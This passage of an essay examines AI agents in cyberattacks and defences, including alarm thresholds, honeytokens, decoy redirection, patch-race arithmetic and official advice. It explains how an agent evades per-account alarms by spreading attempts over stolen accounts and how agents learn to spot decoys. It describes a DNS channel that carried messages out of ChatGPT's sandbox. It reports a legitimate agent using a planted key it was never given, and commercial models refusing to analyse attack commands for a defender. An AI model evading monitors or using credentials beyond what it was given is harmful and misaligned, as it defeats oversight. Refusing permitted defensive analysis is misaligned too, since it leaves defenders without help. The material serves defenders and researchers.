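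### The yearly test

Many organisations hire a penetration tester once a year. A flaw that appears at a random time then waits six months on average for the next test, and longer if the tester misses it. If tests take place at intervals of T and each has an independent chance d of finding the flaw, the average wait is

T × (1/d − 1/2)

On the university network where ARTEMIS ran, none of the ten professionals found more than about a quarter of the flaws they found together. If each test has a 25% chance of finding a given flaw, the flaw stays open for an average of 42 months with yearly tests and three and a half weeks with weekly ones.

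The weekly figure is optimistic if an agent keeps missing the same flaw for the same reason. At £150 each, 52 weekly tests also cost £7,800 in tokens, more than the £5,000 assumed for an expert, and someone still has to check the reports. A company could save money by testing only after changes, but it would then miss flaws that newer models are the first to find.

In Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To "Get Ahead"*, the NCSC's operations director says that the government is using AI to find vulnerabilities that would otherwise have taken weeks or months to find. This supports searching more often, but it doesn't show that organisations can repair flaws at the same rate. If nobody reads the results of a weekly test, the system stays as open as before.

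### Alarms set for a person's pace

Security teams can't investigate every failed request, so they set thresholds for which ones to examine. Rob T. Lee, former chief of research at the training organisation SANS, says the early probes in the Hugging Face intrusion were each too minor for anyone to escalate. He adds that most response plans rest on an unstated assumption that the intruder will pause between phases, get tired of failing, and leave real evidence. Lee helped write the Cloud Security Alliance's review of the intrusion and advises readers to discount his enthusiasm for the review.

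An alarm threshold for each account has the same weakness as a limit on guesses. If the alarm sounds when one account is refused ten times in an hour, an agent with 20 stolen accounts can be refused nine times on each, or 180 times an hour in total, without setting it off. Lowering the threshold would cause more false alarms from badly written programs. Adding up the refusals from all accounts used on the same machine would expose the agent, unless it spread its work across many machines.

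The time allowed for a response also matters. At five actions a minute, roughly the pace of the busiest day at Hugging Face, an agent can complete 150 more actions in the half hour a responder needs to reach a keyboard. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) reports that by late August criminals and spies were already using a tool of this kind, ARTEX, an attack framework released in July 2026. In some cases they had privileged access within hours of picking a target.

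An automatic response can be much faster. Ghifiardi connected a decoy login page to the gateway in front of his records service, so that anyone who tried the page lost access. He gave the test client that played the attacker a valid credential, so that only detection could stop it. The gateway refused the client's next request for the records within 303 milliseconds of the start of the decoy login. A legitimate client then made 100 requests, and all succeeded. This was a single demonstration in a small system with no ordinary traffic, where false alarms did no harm. A company that cuts off accounts automatically will sometimes cut off its own staff, so Ghifiardi recommends narrow, easily reversed blocks like his own, which lasted 15 minutes.

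Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos takes a calmer view of detection in *When the "attacker" is an AI agent*. He points out that the Hugging Face attack was loud and that existing tools caught it. He thinks stealth will be hard for agents to learn, because there is no public collection of examples to train on and training on coding tasks doesn't reward a model for going unnoticed. Lee's account is compatible with this, though the tools caught the attack too late to keep the agents out of several clusters.

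Analysts at McKerchar's own company found a reason for doubt about stealth when they discovered an attacker using a dozen AI agents to test ways of evading security software on individual machines. The agents produced nearly 80 modules, covering more than 70 techniques, in days instead of weeks. An attacker who has a copy of the defender's software can see whether it raises an alarm, which gives the agents clear feedback they would not get from a real network.

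### Delaying an agent or removing the path

Ghifiardi also tested removing the weakness, a page meant for developers that displayed the real key. A model with four billion parameters, very small by current standards, had to take records from the service. The researcher told it where to look for information and where the records were. The model took the records in all 20 sessions when the page was available and in none when it was switched off.

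The result was nearly guaranteed, because the service had only one planted weakness. With only twenty sessions, the true success rate could also be as high as 16%. The result still illustrates the difference between the two kinds of protection. If the developer page had only been moved to a less obvious address or made slower to respond, an agent that kept trying could still have reached the key.

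A company can also remove standing administrator rights, which an account holds even when no one is using them. At Marlow Maps, a developer might instead request the rights for a particular job and lose them two hours later. If she does this once a week, she has them just over 1% of the time. An agent can still wait until she has the rights, or request them itself if that takes only a click on a machine it controls. This works much better if a second person has to approve the request from a separate device.

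Requiring two keys for the same action follows a similar logic. If an agent has a 10% chance of finding each key and the searches are independent, it has a 1% chance of finding both. If a developer has saved both keys in one file, the chance is 10% again.

Network separation puts a barrier between groups of machines, so a stolen key is useless without a connection to the system that accepts it. One wrong setting can undo this protection, as a router error did on AISI's Zero Energy range. Exceptions can also weaken it. SANS Internet Storm Center describes a case involving the isolated environment in which ChatGPT runs code. OpenAI had blocked ordinary web traffic from it but still allowed the lookups that translate website names into network addresses, and the security company Check Point showed that these lookups could carry messages in both directions. OpenAI fixed this in February 2026,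 and there was no evidence that anyone had abused it.

All of these measures still depend on somebody getting the settings right. When the settings are right, an agent gains nothing from further attempts, whereas it eventually gets past a protection that only delays it.

### Decoys and planted keys

A defender can also make searching risky for an intruder. A honeytoken is a fake credential planted so that any use of it raises an alarm. Suppose an agent finds ten keys, nine of them fake, and tries them in random order. It has a 10% chance of using the real one first. If using a fake key gets the agent shut out for good, its overall chance of success is also 10%, however many more attempts it could have made.

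The calculation assumes that the agent can't tell the keys apart, that it has to try them, and that somebody acts on the alarm. Controlled tests from late 2026 cast some doubt on each assumption.

In Ghifiardi's first test, the decoys sat next to a real leaked key. The model read the real key, took the records and never touched a decoy. He then replaced the leaked key with a fake one and tested the smaller, four-billion-parameter model. That model used the fake key in 19 of 20 sessions, and the service cut it off each time. It got no records in any of the 20 sessions, but it also got none when the defender switched the page off. The fake key therefore added detection but no measurable prevention. Early detection could well prevent some damage in a system with other open weaknesses, but the experiment had no such weaknesses.

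Roh and colleagues went further by moving the attacker to an isolated copy of the application. Before any attack, Claude Opus 4.8 read each application's source code and planned fake pages and credentials for it, which typically cost a little over $2 per application. A program in front of the application then monitored each visitor. If a visitor used a fake credential, opened a fake page or sent an attack to a place the plan had marked as risky, every later response to that visitor came from the isolated copy.

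| Test | Attacker | Real system compromised, no defence | Real system compromised, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghifiardi, page switched off | Small local model | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Ghifiardi, planted key | Small local model | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Roh and colleagues, tasks used in the design | Claude Opus 4.8 | 26 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| Roh and colleagues, same tasks | ARTEX | 20 of 40 | 0 of 40 (31 valid runs) |
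| Roh and colleagues, new tasks | ARTEX | 15 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

In about half of its runs against the decoys, ARTEX successfully attacked the copy rather than the original. It also reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of 120 tasks. In five of those reports, it correctly labelled something else as a decoy. The researchers had told the attackers to be sceptical of convenient shortcuts, so the results don't depend on a completely trusting agent.

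An attack can still succeed before the program identifies the visitor as an intruder. Each attacker in the tests also kept a single identity throughout, but on the open internet an intruder can return from a new address as an unknown visitor.

Moving the attacker away from the real target appears to matter a good deal. Roh and colleagues cite AgentTrap, which places decoys beside the vulnerable page but leaves that page within reach. It cut the attackers' success only from 95.8% to 79.2%. Another system, AgentSnare, drew agents into a fake machine, and none compromised the real target on 15 tasks. The teams tested against different attackers, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

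Attackers can prepare for decoys too. *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) gave two groups of agents the same models, tools and targets, but told only one group how to recognise common decoy systems. That group identified 97% of the decoys, compared with 19% for the other, and mistook the real service for a decoy in only 0.7% of cases. Both groups saw much the same evidence. Lee wrote in July that agents can't easily tell real credentials and systems from fake ones, but that now seems true only of agents without such instructions. However, the decoys in this test were well-known free programs, and researchers have published ways to spot them. An agent has much less evidence to work with when a fake key looks like all of a company's other keys.

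Some decoys contain hidden instructions meant to make an agent reveal or sabotage itself. According to *Say Shibboleth* (2026), developers increasingly train models to resist such instructions, so these decoys may stop working. Other decoys are meant to waste an agent's search budget, but *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (2026) points out that an agent, unlike a fixed script, can decide that a suspicious machine isn't worth further effort and move on.

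Decoys also depend on the assumption that honest users never touch them. In one of Ghifiardi's tests, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but found the planted one, used it instead, and lost its access. A company whose coding agents look for keys when they get stuck can expect its own staff's work to set off alarms. These alarms don't indicate an intrusion, but they are still useful because they show that an agent is using credentials nobody gave it.

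### Whether attackers or defenders gain

Defenders can run the same searches as attackers, and run them first. They have the source code, permission to test and no need to hide. In their essay, Schneier, Adkins and Evron mention an August 2025 contest held by DARPA, a US defence research agency, in which seven teams' systems found 54 vulnerabilities in four hours of computing. They imagine companies continuously searching for and repairing flaws, with AI writing many of the repairs, though they call this speculation. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, which introduces joint work with the NCSC, also proposes using AI to harden systems, investigate threats and automate responses. It suggests organisations that prepare now can keep an advantage.

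The argument that attackers have the advantage is that they need only one path in and don't have to repair anything. The same essay warns that defenders can no longer assume, as they long have, that they will have time to fix a flaw after it becomes known.

A simple model shows how much the repair time matters. Suppose an attacker finds a given flaw at an average rate b per day, the defender finds it at rate a, and a repair takes R days. If both start on the same day, the chance that the defender finds and repairs the flaw before the attacker finds it is

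a / (a + b) × e^(−bR)

The table gives this chance for an attacker who takes ten days on average.

| Defender's search | Repair takes 30 days | Repair takes 1 day |
|---|---|---|
| As fast as the attacker's | 2.5% | 45% |
| Five times as fast | 4% | 75% |

If repairs take a month, searching for flaws five times as fast hardly helps the defender. The attacker also needs only one success. If ten separate flaws each open a path, the defender repairs all ten in time in only about 6% of cases, even under the most favorable conditions in the table.

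A head start greatly improves the defender's chances. If the defender begins 90 days before the attacker, searches no faster and needs 30 days for each repair, it has a 99.8% chance of removing any given flaw before the attack begins, and about a 98% chance of removing all ten. The advantage therefore lasts only if the defender uses it early, and each new model or change to the system may restart the race.

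People still set the pace of repair. A repair can break something that customers depend on, so an organisation can't accept every change an agent proposes. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre wrote after its trial that AI showed promise in ranking flaws and drafting repairs, but that this work must not overwhelm the people who review it. The next phase will extend the search from published code to private systems.

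Defenders also need access to the best models. A commentary for RUSI, a British defence research institute, argues that human experts can't substitute for these tools, so defenders will need them just to keep up and will risk depending on the companies that supply them. Hugging Face had a version of this problem when commercial models refused to analyse its attackers' commands. The British government is responding partly by building its own defences. Futurescot reports that the NCSC is launching a "Cyber Shield", which will use AI agents to identify and respond to attacks nationally. This is still a plan, with no results to compare with the evidence from attackers.

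Large organisations seem likely to gain on balance if they own their code, employ people to repair it and get early access to new models. A company like Marlow Maps has few of these advantages. It rents most of its software, so its suppliers can make many of the repairs, but only its own staff can change the dashboard password.

### The same advice, with a higher price for ignoring it

Much of the official advice in 2026 is familiar. The British government's open letter recommends a certification scheme for protecting against the most common attacks, according to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*. NI Cyber Security Centre's *How Frontier AI Is Changing Cybersecurity* stresses strong fundamentals and a response plan that staff have tested. NCSC New Zealand's *Frontier AI* (2026) calls effective security controls the best line of defence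 as new vulnerabilities continue to appear.

McKerchar agrees, because the agents at Hugging Face exploited a flaw, stole credentials and reused them to move around, as human intruders do. He therefore recommends blocking whole attack techniques instead of racing to fix each flaw, controlling identities closely, and exposing fewer systems to the internet. SANS Internet Storm Center likewise thinks AI is changing the cost, speed and scale of attacks, but not their nature. Its case rested partly on 2026 benchmarks such as ExploitGym, in which the strongest models solved only about 10–20% of the exploitation tasks. That evidence is now weaker, since two models had solved AISI's Zero Energy range by December, but the argument about familiar techniques doesn't depend on it.

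The evidence mostly supports this view. Default passwords, exposed keys and excess permissions recur in both the authorised tests and the real intrusions, and in Ghifiardi's experiment all of the prevention came from removing the weakness. Sophos sells security products, so it benefits if people believe that existing kinds of tools still work, but the government agencies, which have no such interest, give similar advice.

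The advice is incomplete without a deadline. A company could follow it by cancelling an exposed key after an hour, which is likely to be in time, or after a year, which is not. The basics also failed to stop the agents' first steps at OpenAI and Hugging Face, because those steps exploited software flaws, but the basics would have limited what the agents could reach afterwards.

At Marlow Maps, following the advice means changing one password, cancelling one key and removing administrator rights from one program. Nobody has done it, because nothing has gone wrong so far. Leaving these weaknesses in place was a reasonable risk for a company with £8,000 worth of data when searching for a way in cost an attacker £5,000.
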